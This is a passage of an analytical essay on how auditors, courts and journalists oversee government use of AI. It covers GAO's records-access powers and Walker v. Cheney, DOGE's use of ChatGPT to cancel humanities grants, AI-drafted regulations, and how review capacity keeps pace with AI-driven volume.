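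5. Without a certificate, the Comptroller General may sue in the federal district court in Washington once 20 days have passed since the report. If the court orders the agency's head to produce the record, it can punish disobedience as contempt.

GAO could therefore sue 40 days after its written request. The agency must provide the information, but GAO can choose whether to take each step to enforce that duty. The law also bars lawsuits over records that another statute specifically exempts, and over activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

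The fourth step lets the president or the budget director stop the process, and the budget director runs an office that GAO audits. At the May 2026 meeting, GAO officials named that office among the least cooperative agencies. Still, whoever blocks a suit has to take personal responsibility and explain why, which is much harder than quietly ignoring GAO's letters.

GAO can also subpoena records from anyone outside the federal government if a law or an agreement, such as a contract, already gives it a right to those records. If the holder refuses, GAO can go to court. It could use this power to get the logs of an agency's AI system from a contractor.

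### Why *Walker v. Cheney* failed

GAO has had the power to sue for records since 1980 and first used it in 2002. The year before, Vice President Dick Cheney led a task force on energy policy. Two ranking House Democrats asked GAO to find out who attended its meetings and how it chose which outsiders to consult. Cheney's office provided some information but refused most of the request.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Walker v. Cheney*, Comptroller General David Walker sent a written demand on 18 July 2001. He later dropped his request for minutes and notes, and filed his report on 17 August. Neither the president nor the budget director issued a certificate. After a pause following the attacks of 11 September, Walker sued in February 2002. FindLaw quotes his warning that failing to pursue the case could lead to "a pattern of records access denials".

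Judge John Bates dismissed the suit that December, almost 17 months after the written demand. He held that Walker lacked standing, which requires a person suing in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. He didn't decide whether GAO was entitled to the records.

Bates reasoned that Walker had lost nothing personally, because the claim would pass to his successor if he retired. GAO had not suffered an injury of its own either, since it investigates on behalf of Congress. That left the harm to Congress, which Bates found too vague. Walker had said the records would help Congress legislate and oversee the executive, but no committee had requested or subpoenaed them, and neither house had authorised the lawsuit. Four senators who chaired committees or subcommittees had urged Walker to continue, but not on their committees' behalf.

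No court had ever ordered the executive to produce a document for Congress or its agents, which also counted against him. Bates thought judges should decide constitutional disputes between the other two branches only as a last resort, but he acknowledged earlier rulings suggesting that a house of Congress or a committee could sue for information it was entitled to.

*Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO's Lawsuit* argues that this reasoning would prevent ordinary law enforcement. The attorney general has only an institutional interest in enforcing criminal law, as does the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in enforcing environmental law, yet both go to court. One possible answer is that those officials belong to the executive, whose constitutional job is to carry out the law, while the Comptroller General works for Congress. Cheney's lawyers argued that Congress couldn't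 give its own agent the power to enforce the law against the executive. Bates didn't need to rule on that argument, so it could come up again in a future case.

GAO decided not to appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the ruling could significantly limit GAO's leverage over the executive. An agency is less likely to yield to the threat of a lawsuit if it expects the court to dismiss the case.

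Congress strengthened the law in 2017. Section 716 now expressly authorises the Comptroller General to sue for records, and requires courts to treat that authorisation as in force until Congress repeals it. This seems to resolve one of Bates's objections, that a general power granted 22 years earlier did not show that the current Congress wanted the case brought. It may not resolve the others, because the standing requirement comes from the Constitution, which Congress can't change by ordinary law.

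Courts might now view GAO's standing to sue differently. *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that only GAO may have standing to sue when a president unlawfully withholds money Congress has approved. The ruling concerned a different statute, so it doesn't settle whether GAO can sue for records.

All of this depends on the American rules about who may sue. A country whose courts will hear a dispute between an auditor and a ministry could get quite different results from a similar access law.

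### Who decides whether to sue?

GAO has found repeated violations of the spending law but hasn't taken the administration to court over them, despite recent calls from members of both parties to sue. Its leaders have advised staff to consider narrowing their requests when agencies are reluctant to hand over records, and to involve supervisors or members of Congress if deadlines pass. GAO has good reasons to be cautious, because it has to work with the same agencies on other audits and losing on appeal would leave it weaker than it is now.

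The Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term, decides whether GAO goes to court. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, for the post. By 1 December a Senate committee had advanced the nomination, but the Republican senator Thom Tillis was keeping it out of a planned vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). If the Senate confirms Ueland, he will decide whether GAO sues the budget office, his former employer and one of the least cooperative offices.

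The OECD's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* notes that many countries give the executive a formal role in appointing the chief auditor. Even when legislators make the final choice, the executive may influence it through its legislative majority. An appointee could weaken a right of access to government data without doing anything improper, simply by choosing not to enforce it.

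Democrats are about to take control of Congress, which may reduce some of the obstacles. Their requests will come from committee chairs, so agencies will no longer be able to object that a ranking member asked. A committee could also issue its own subpoena, or a house could endorse a lawsuit by GAO. Either step would supply the backing that Bates found missing in 2002, but GAO might still not get the records, or might get them too late.

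### Would standing access work better than requests?

When auditors rely on requests, officials can delay an audit by not answering an email. If auditors have standing access, a continuing electronic connection to government data, officials have to cut off the data or tamper with it to obstruct them, and the auditors can see when the data stopped.

Requests also reveal what auditors are looking for. An agency that receives a request for one team's sign-in records knows which team is being examined and can prepare its explanation. If the auditor already receives all the sign-in logs, it can look for unusual activity without warning the agency. This arrangement also suits AI, because a model can check new records every day, while a request produces a batch of old ones.

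The OECD describes electronic reporting systems in Georgia and Colombia that show part of how this could work. In Georgia, public bodies send the State Audit Office their plans for carrying out its recommendations, along with evidence and progress updates. The system tracks deadlines, and parliament can access it directly. In Colombia, the law requires bodies with audit findings against them to draw up an improvement plan and upload progress reports. Their internal control offices validate the evidence before the national auditor checks it.

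Both systems should make it harder for an agency to ignore a recommendation unnoticed, and one might do the same at the US Treasury's payments bureau if the bureau used it. But they deal with the final stage of oversight, after the auditor has made its findings. The audited bodies also choose what evidence to upload, so auditors don't see the underlying data directly.

All of Estonia's public bodies use the same accounting codes and report regularly to a central system, which automatically checks that the figures agree. The executive runs this system, and the OECD doesn't present it as a direct connection for auditors. But the shared codes would make such a connection much more useful, because a model could compare two ministries without first establishing whether "consultancy" in one meant the same as "professional services" in the other.

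Standing access has its own weaknesses. The executive still decides what goes into its systems, and officials can move sensitive work to a system that isn't connected. New bodies are especially hard to cover. GAO could not have anticipated DOGE in an access agreement negotiated in 2024, although such an agreement might have covered the sign-in logs of the systems DOGE's teams later used. If an agency cut the connection, the auditor would again have to send letters and threaten to sue.

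Giving auditors broad access to data also creates a security risk. The Treasury audit showed that people with broad access to payment systems can mishandle information if controls are weak, and auditors could do the same. An audit office connected to dozens of agencies would also attract hackers. The office would need to limit its staff's access and log what they did, and someone else would have to check the logs.

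Standing access would probably help a good deal against delay and selective disclosure, but much less against open refusal. The OECD's examples can't confirm this, because they don't describe how well the systems worked when a government wanted to obstruct its auditor. A better test would compare how often agencies delay or withhold data before and after an auditor gets standing access, particularly in politically sensitive audits. Systems that comply with subpoenas automatically would go further, but they raise harder design questions.

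### Privacy and lawsuits

Privacy law limits how GAO can use data more than whether GAO can get it. GAO must keep a record as confidential as the head of the agency that supplied it must, and GAO staff face the same penalties for leaks. GAO must also protect people from unwarranted invasions of privacy. An agency that tells GAO a database is too personal to share therefore needs a more specific ground for refusing, such as a statute that exempts the data. Even so, agencies rarely hand over personnel data, according to NOTUS.

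AI makes these duties harder to fulfil. Two datasets that reveal little separately may identify someone when a model combines them. GAO would also need to be sure that any outside company running its models kept the data as secure as the law requires.

Lawsuits are a more awkward obstacle to getting data. The Department of Health and Human Services gave GAO many of the documents it wanted about DOGE, plus written explanations, but refused to provide screenshots or a routine walk-through of its systems because it worried about discrepancies between what it told GAO and what it produced in court. GAO's lawyer proposed several ways to address this concern. Within about two hours, a department attorney replied that the department's position hadn't changed and that it wanted to close the audit.

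The screenshots and walk-through mattered because GAO wanted to check the written explanations against the systems. A mismatch would be an important finding, though a government lawyer has reason to worry about inconsistent evidence. Section 716 makes no exception for pending lawsuits, although a presidential certificate might cover some legal papers, such as internal advice from an agency's lawyers. Opponents quickly take many controversial programmes to court, so an exception for litigation would keep auditors away from the programmes that most need checking.

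### Classified AI

GAO's right of access is weakest for intelligence activities. If the president designates an activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, the agency involved still has a general duty to provide information, but GAO can't sue for records about the activity.

Intelligence agencies were resisting GAO long before they had modern AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Bill Would Enable GAO to Aid Intelligence Oversight* (2006) describes a bill that would have given GAO the power to audit these agencies, which had long opposed such audits. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Akaka, complained that the agencies stonewalled GAO even when the responsible congressional committees had asked it to investigate. Such resistance is hard to blame on ranking members or on one president.

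A secret government system that uses AI is also hard to explain, a combination Deeks calls a "double black box". Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. An auditor with security clearance would still need test results, logs and enough technical knowledge to use them. Better ways of explaining a model's decisions wouldn't help an auditor who isn't allowed to know the model exists.

Because the president can designate activities as exempt, an agency might also be tempted to describe a data-analysis system as counterintelligence work, partly to keep GAO away from it. But the exemption doesn't automatically cover everything in national security. Software that schedules aircraft repairs is not foreign intelligence just because the military uses it, so GAO could still sue for its records unless another exemption applied.

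Section 716 doesn't authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress itself, so legislators could still investigate a system that GAO can't reach. They would have to work without GAO's auditors, which was Akaka's complaint in 2006. Rozenshtein's proposed inspector general for AI, with clearance to examine classified systems, would give Congress another source of expertise. That official would work inside the executive and need legal protection against a president who wanted to keep the results secret.

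## What can courts and journalists check without an auditor's access?

Courts and journalists lack GAO's general right to government data. Judges depend on the parties to a case and the administrative record, and journalists on public records, freedom-of-information requests and willing sources. Even so, scholars who sued over cancelled grants learned in detail how one DOGE team had made its decisions, while GAO struggled to learn which systems the teams at other agencies could use. The judge in the scholars' case could order the government to produce its files, and DOGE's staff had to answer questions under oath.

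### The humanities grants case

In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, cancelled over $100 million in grants to more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful. Her opinion, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, explains how two DOGE staff members used ChatGPT to choose many of the grants to cancel.

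NEH staff had rated recent grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox of DOGE then looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had marked as unrelated. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

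ChatGPT linked a whaling museum's new pavilion to DEI because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. It also flagged an edition of ancient Roman laws because the work would help people understand Roman history. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, didn't know that a chatbot had written these reasons, but he asked DOGE to spare the projects whose reasons showed no link to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and DOGE sent the cancellation notices under McDonald's name.

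The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, all from NEH, and wrongly presented it as complete. In December 2025, Judge McMahon found that the record didn't explain how anyone had chosen the grants and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT.

The government argued that if the sorting had discriminated against certain viewpoints, ChatGPT was responsible. McMahon replied that DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name a single grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer. McMahon held that the cancellations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Her ruling didn't bar agencies from using AI. A court would face a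 different case if an agency head had the authority to cancel grants and used a model to apply lawful criteria.

Using ChatGPT left evidence that a quick human review might not have. The question and answers were in a spreadsheet with a row for each grant, so the plaintiffs could show Judge McMahon how poor the reasoning was. DOGE had also put the grants through one central process, which allowed her to treat the grant holders as a class and decide their claims together. She contrasted this with a Supreme Court case against Walmart, in which workers couldn't sue as a group because local managers had made separate decisions. If an agency replaces thousands of officials' judgements with one prompt, a court may find it easier to overturn all the results at once, at least in countries that allow class actions.

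### Rules that show no sign of AI

McMahon could tell that NEH's record was incomplete because it didn't explain how anyone had selected the grants. But a language model can write the many pages of reasons and replies to public comments that usually come with a new regulation.

Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) outlines an argument by Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, that AI-written rules could escape challenge. Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because the agency misused AI must first know that the agency used it. The text may not reveal this, because AI-generated prose can pass as human, and agencies don't say which rules they used AI to write. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume officials did their duties properly unless there is evidence otherwise. The prompts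 and drafts that might supply that evidence are in the agency's files, and the presumption gives a judge a reason not to order the agency to hand them over.

Agencies disclose some of their AI use in general terms. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that judges whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation, which reportedly also plans to draft rules with AI, uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Readers of such reports learn that the tools exist, but not whether an agency used them on the rule they want to challenge.

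Poor quality used to be a clue that AI had drafted a document. In *AI-Generated Regulations*, Raso (2025) compared a transport rule drafted by AI with the department's real one. The AI draft was cursory, and its recommendations seemed to depend too much on how many commenters held a view and too little on their evidence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a court can no longer assume that a person wrote a long and careful explanation.

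Authorship can matter even when the reasons are good. According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, American law treats written replies to comments as a sign that officials have thought about them, and that sign means less when a model can write the replies in seconds. The post acknowledges that officials may also be too attached to a proposal to consider comments sincerely. In another post, Dooling argues that having an official approve a model's work isn't enough for significant rules, because they involve choices about values that AI systems can't make.

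A court can review a rule's content without knowing who wrote it. Challengers can use their own models to look for major comments that the agency ignored or studies that it described inaccurately. In 2025 DOGE proposed using AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations and, according to Notice & Comment, promised to save 93% of the staff hours. The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* reports that an employee at the housing department, which tried out the tool, said it had misread the law and wrongly concluded that some regulations went beyond it. An outsider could have found that mistake by comparing the tool's analysis with the statute, but would have had much more trouble finding out whether any official had seriously considered keeping a regulation.

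Agencies could make rules easier to challenge by recording which parts AI drafted and keeping the prompts. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, supports disclosure and cites the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. But it quotes the Conference as suggesting only that agencies "might prioritize transparency". Agencies have also long paid contractors to help write rules. Dooling and Potter warned in *Regulatory Body Shops* that this could create conflicts of interest, weaken agencies' reasoning and leave them less able to write rules themselves. A disclosure requirement that covered only AI would not show which parts contractors wrote.

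### Court orders that come too late

An injunction is a court order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. It works best before an action is complete. After that, a court may be able to reverse the action, but sometimes it can only offer compensation. The NEH case shows how far a court can fall behind:

- On 12 March 2025 Fox and Cavanaugh first met NEH's leaders.
- Between 1 and 3 April DOGE sent out the cancellation notices.
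- On 1 May the first group of plaintiffs sued.
- On 25 July McMahon issued a temporary injunction.
- On 18 December she found the administrative record incomplete.
- On 7 May 2026 she gave her final ruling.

DOGE chose and cancelled the grants in three weeks, but the court took just over a year to decide the case. The July injunction stopped the government from committing the money to anything else, so the court could still offer a remedy, but the cancellations were still in effect when McMahon gave her final ruling. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft, had a $60,000 grant that was due to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. The ruling came a week after it would have ended. McMahon didn't order the government to pay immediately, and grant holders may need to sue separately in another court to get their money.

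Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally tried to act fast so that government employees couldn't stall. ChatGPT probably accounted for only part of DOGE's speed, since two people could have skimmed the short grant descriptions in a few days. An agency that used AI agents to choose the grants, write the notices and send them might finish within hours.

AI can help people sue sooner, but that wouldn't have been enough here, because even a lawsuit on 4 April would have come after the notices. A court can restore a grant, but the problem is worse when it can't undo the harm, such as when an agency has published personal data. O'Keefe and colleagues add that government AI agents acting online might not identify themselves, so a victim might not know whom to sue.

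One remedy would be a law requiring agencies to announce any mass automated decision and wait, say, 30 days before it took effect. Agencies would lose some of the benefit of speed, and they would want an exception for emergencies. Legislators would have to draft that exception carefully, because DOGE's notices to grant holders cited "exceptional circumstances" to justify skipping the usual notification process.

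### More filings, but not more judges

If AI makes it cheaper to sue, more people will be able to challenge the government, but courts may not be able to handle the added cases. Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year. State courts handle roughly 100 million cases. If AI brought even a tenth of the unresolved problems to state courts, their caseload would rise by 12%. The estimate measures unmet need, not filings written with AI. Federal courts, which hear most challenges to federal agencies, might see a smaller increase. Some of the new cases would also be abusive, because high costs currently deter bad claims as well as good ones.

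*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes legal outputs, such as briefs and motions, from outcomes, such as a settled dispute, and explains why better tools may not help people win. A client's chances often depend on having better lawyers than the other side. If both sides use AI to write more and stronger arguments, each does more work and neither becomes much more likely to win.

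Digital documents had a similar effect on discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant material. Search software made documents easier to review, but there were also far more of them. Lawyers could raise their opponents' costs by asking for too much, or bury a damaging page among thousands of irrelevant ones. A trade association for defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over 1,000 pages for every page they used at trial. Large companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the increase.

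In cases against the government, AI should help challengers most when an agency hands over too many documents. A model can search 3,700 documents quickly, but it couldn't have found any mention of ChatGPT in NEH's original 27.

Judges will also have more to read. Curl and colleagues expect them to take longer over cases or delegate more to assistants. Arbel worries that courts will protect themselves by narrowing people's rights, as they have often done when new technology or social change brought more cases. Judges might, for example, demand stronger evidence or dismiss more claims as trivial. Rules tightened in response to weak cases could also make it harder to bring a strong one against an agency. If the rules had made it harder to get documents beyond the first record, the NEH plaintiffs might never have seen Fox's prompt.

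Arbel wants courts to use AI to manage cases and in judges' own work. This would save reading time, but Curl and colleagues think people will still want human judges to decide cases, which will limit how much faster courts can become. DOGE accepted no such limit when it cancelled grants without reading the applications.

### What can journalists get?

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if the agencies don't provide them. Reporters can use AI to write more precise requests and search the records they receive, but they still have to wait for an answer.

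On 1 September 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued over the government's framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. The White House says the framework is voluntary and was completed on 1 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group had asked for information about the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it. The administration had described the framework only in general terms. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology.

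Protect Democracy asked for a preliminary injunction on the day it sued, because an ordinary lawsuit could continue long after the government had decided which models companies could release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government was still withholding information about the framework. Officials may have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as companies' technical information or the weaknesses testers look for, but it is much harder to see why the public shouldn't know the framework's legal basis.

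Freedom-of-information laws can also cover officials' own use of AI. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used the UK's law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked the chatbot why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The questions were minor, but the release is a useful example for anyone seeking the prompts behind a more important decision.

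When official requests fail, journalists may still get the material they need from a leak. A source gave ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, the code for an AI tool that DOGE had used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, along with the contracts it had flagged. The reporters read the prompts and showed the material to about half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing, who all thought the tool was flawed (Roberts, Coleman and Umansky, 2025, *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*).

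The tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. It had examined only the opening part of each contract. It valued more than 1,000 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The reporters identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The overlap doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, and the engineer who built it said people should check its results before acting on them. Still, one source gave ProPublica a closer look at DOGE's work in the department than GAO later got by asking.

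AI can also help newsrooms watch public institutions continuously. CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom in California, runs a service called Digital Democracy that uses AI to transcribe state legislative hearings. The service combines the transcripts with records of bills, votes and donations, and sends reporters tips about unusual patterns. In 2024 CalMatters journalists analysed more than a million votes and found that Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time on average. Members often blocked a bill by not voting, which let them avoid going on record against it. Reporters still have to check the tips, because a transcript may contain errors and an odd pattern may have an innocent explanation.

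Digital Democracy depends on a legislature that meets and votes in public. An executive agency makes most of its decisions in private, so a similar service could follow its published rules, contracts and notices but not its internal debates. Lawsuits sometimes reveal what such a service would miss. When humanities groups asked McMahon to rule in their favour in March 2026, they used depositions and internal records to describe DOGE's role, as AHA's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026) explains. Journalists could report on that evidence two months before the ruling.

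### Would AI remove the people who leak or refuse?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that replacing officials with AI agents would make abuses easier to hide, unless the law requires otherwise. They point out that officials exposed the Abu Ghraib prison abuses and that Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed surveillance programmes in 2013. Officials also have motives for refusing unlawful orders, including the fear that a later president might prosecute them. An AI agent has none of these motives by default. Officials could therefore give AI the work they most want to keep secret.

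So far, the government's use of AI has given people more to talk about. The housing department employee anonymously described the deregulation tool's mistakes, and a source gave ProPublica the contract tool's code. In Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*, the Transportation Department's former acting AI chief compared drafting rules with Google's Gemini to having "a high school intern" do it. NEH staff were also open with grant holders. The agency's chief information officer wrote to one that "DOGE did indeed cancel your award."

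But all these people worked with or alongside the AI systems. If AI replaces most of them, there will be fewer possible sources. Suppose, for simplicity, that each person who knows about an abuse independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is then about 87% if 200 people know, but only about 10% if ten do.

Still, each remaining source could reveal more. A hundred officials who quietly apply an unwritten policy may leave little proof of it, whereas a prompt can contain the whole policy in one sentence. An engineer with access to the system might be able to copy the prompt and every decision it produced. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether AI could give whistleblowers a safe, anonymous way to contact inspectors general or Congress. Designers might also build systems that report wrongdoing themselves.

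The claim is stronger for refusal than for leaks. One leaker can expose an abuse even if hundreds of colleagues go along with it, but one person's refusal stops it only if nobody else can do the job. McDonald's objections to the NEH list didn't save the grants, because DOGE could send the notices without him. Officials' reluctance did slow the work at NEH, which Cavanaugh complained had been "dragging out for two or three weeks". AI agents that could carry out the whole process would remove even that delay, which gives courts time they need.

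AI companies can refuse too. Anthropic would not allow unrestricted military use of its models, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal punishment for the company's criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. A company can reject a whole category of work, which no single official can do, but its refusal has little effect if the government can quickly turn to a competitor.

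Legislatures could preserve some of the protection that reluctant officials now provide. They could require a named person to approve the most serious automated decisions, with enough time to read the case and legal protection for refusing. They could also extend whistleblower protection to the engineers and contractors who run government AI, since they may be the only people left who know what it is doing.

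## When is checking cheaper than acting?

If a named person has to read each automated decision before approving it, the agency can act no faster than its reviewers can read. Overseers outside the agency can't limit its pace this way. They have to handle whatever it produces with the staff they have, so their ability to keep up depends on whether AI reduces the work of checking as much as the work of acting.

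### A formula for coverage

Review coverage, the share of executive actions that an overseer examines, depends on three quantities:

coverage = budget ÷ (cost of one review × number of actions)

Suppose AI multiplies the number of actions by *g* and divides the cost of each review by *h*, while the overseer's budget grows by a factor of *b*. Coverage, the share of actions the overseer can review, is then *h* × *b* ÷ *g* times its old level, so it rises only if *h* × *b* is greater than *g*.

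In an invented example, a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its auditor has a budget of $1 million and spends $100 on each review, so it can review 10,000 claims, or 10% of the total. AI then lets the agency decide a million claims a year and cuts the cost of a review to $25, but the auditor's budget stays the same. The auditor now reviews 40,000 claims, four times as many, but only 4% of the total. To get back to 10%, the auditor would have to cut the cost of a review to $10 or persuade the legislature to raise its budget to $2.5 million.

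Making reviews ten times faster is hard because AI speeds up only part of the work. If reading takes 80% of a reviewer's time and judging takes 20%, a tool that reads ten times faster makes the whole review only about 3.6 times faster. Even a tool that did all the reading instantly would make the review only five times faster, because the judging would still take as long.

Agencies face the same kind of limit, because a model can draft a regulation in minutes but the public still needs weeks to comment on it. But agencies can sometimes shorten or skip their slow steps, as DOGE did when it cancelled humanities grants without reading the applications. Auditors can't skip the judging, because it is an essential part of an audit.

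Some actions are more worth reviewing than others, but the formula weights them all equally. An auditor with a good idea of where the problems are may find more of them in a targeted 4% of claims than in a random 10%. The formula also holds only if the auditor can get the files.

### The Transportation Department's plan

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Complex rules have often taken months or years. According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan said the department was "flooding the zone" and didn't need perfect or even very good rules, only ones that were "good enough."

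The 20-minute figure is a poor guide to how much faster the department could work. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing and staff could do the rest. If the remaining 10% to 20% took as long as it does now, the writing would go five to ten times faster, a big change but far smaller than going from a year to 20 minutes. The remaining part may also be the hardest. One employee recalled that the sample document Gemini produced seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that has legal force.

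The department's own lawyers and specialists check a draft first, and there are now fewer of them. Since President Trump returned to office, the department has lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. In the formula's terms, *b* has fallen below one inside the department just as *g* is meant to rise. Outside overseers would then receive more rules, each probably checked less.

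There were also reasons to doubt that AI would lead to a surge in new rules. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rulemaking, but two senior federal technology officials were sceptical, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing." ProPublica identified only one AI-drafted rule, an aviation rule that the department had not yet published.

The U.S. Department of Transportation has since slowed some of its rulemaking through *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 27 May. The department must now give the public an additional chance to comment if a new rule would cost the economy at least $100 million a year or eliminate 75,000 jobs over five years. A repeal that only reduces companies' costs would probably not reach these thresholds, because they measure costs. The department must also identify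 at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation, so one new rule could give overseers ten repeals to examine as well.

The same rule ended the department's monthly report on significant rulemakings, which the department said duplicated a government-wide agenda published twice a year. The six-month gap between editions matters much more to people who watch for new rules if the department meets Zerzan's target, because a rule could then go from idea to White House review without appearing in either one.

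The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) AI policy, dated 26 August, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in documents that set out a final action. The policy leaves the day it takes effect blank. It sets no review time and no limit on how many documents one person may validate, so either a careful review or a quick signature could satisfy the requirement.

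The policy also requires the department to delete prompts and AI outputs after seven days. Staff must first move any official records into a proper filing system, so a prompt that shaped a rule may survive if someone recognises its importance within a week. In the humanities grants case, the government took more than eight months after the cancellations to produce the documents that revealed DOGE's use of ChatGPT. Without the prompts, a challenger has to infer the policy from the results, which adds work to each review.

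Courts might slow the department down. According to SEJ's summary of Bloomberg's August report, former federal officials warned that judges could overturn actions associated with AI. If judges struck down many hasty rules, the department would have to rewrite them, and the number of rules that lasted might grow very little.

### DOGE's deregulation tool

DOGE's plan to repeal half of all federal regulations relied on SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Gemini. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* says the tool is named after its creator, a third-year economics undergraduate. PYMNTS's *DOGE Develops Custom AI Model for Regulatory ‘Delete’ List*, an account of a *Washington Post* report, says the Department of Housing and Urban Development used it to decide on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. The tool had also reportedly written all of the Consumer Financial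 Protection Bureau's deregulations.

HUD's staff could disagree with the tool, but the procedure made it easier to agree. FedScoop quotes instructions, released under the freedom-of-information law, that treated the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Employees who objected had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet, while those who agreed could move on to the next section. With 100 sections a day, even a conscientious reviewer would have had to choose which objections to spend time on.

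The tool was meant to make the later stages equally quick. In the documents HUD (2026) released, the software groups public comments by argument, the legal team selects the arguments to use in the final rule, and the system emails a draft of that rule "within a few minutes". The lawyers then edit and submit it. They would need far longer to check whether the software's grouping left out an important comment.

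FedScoop's source couldn't tell from the documents whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule because of SweetREX. Across the government, repeals seem to have moved much more slowly than recommendations. The White House's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 646 deregulatory actions in the year to September 2025, compared with five significant new regulations. Only 218 of those actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations, and the rest dealt with guidance, policies and similar documents.

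One action can remove many sections, so the 218 actions can't be compared directly with DOGE's target. But they probably amount to far less than the half of all federal rules that DOGE had hoped to eliminate by January 2026. Overseers should therefore be careful about which actions they count. AI has greatly increased the number of repeals that officials can propose, but a court or legislature mainly has to deal with those that take effect.

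### What happened when programmers wrote more code

Governments publish very little about how much time their reviewers spend on each decision, so the best evidence on volume and review comes from software development. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. This produces a record of who wrote each change and who checked it.

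*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

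The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84% as AI tools took over much of the work. Human review also became less thorough. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

These figures fit the coverage formula. The number of pull requests with a written human comment must have risen by about two-thirds. Since there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, each commented on only about a tenth more pull requests. So *g* was 3.1, *b* was 1.5 and *h*, for careful human review, was about 1.1. This calculation is rough, but He and colleagues also found directly that the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Careful human review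 barely got faster, even though the company had good AI tools and let its staff use them without limit.

It is less clear whether this hurt the company. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes within two weeks. Perhaps many of the old reviews had added little, or the automated reviewers were good enough to replace them. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Although they found no sudden drop in quality, they can't rule out a gradual decline.

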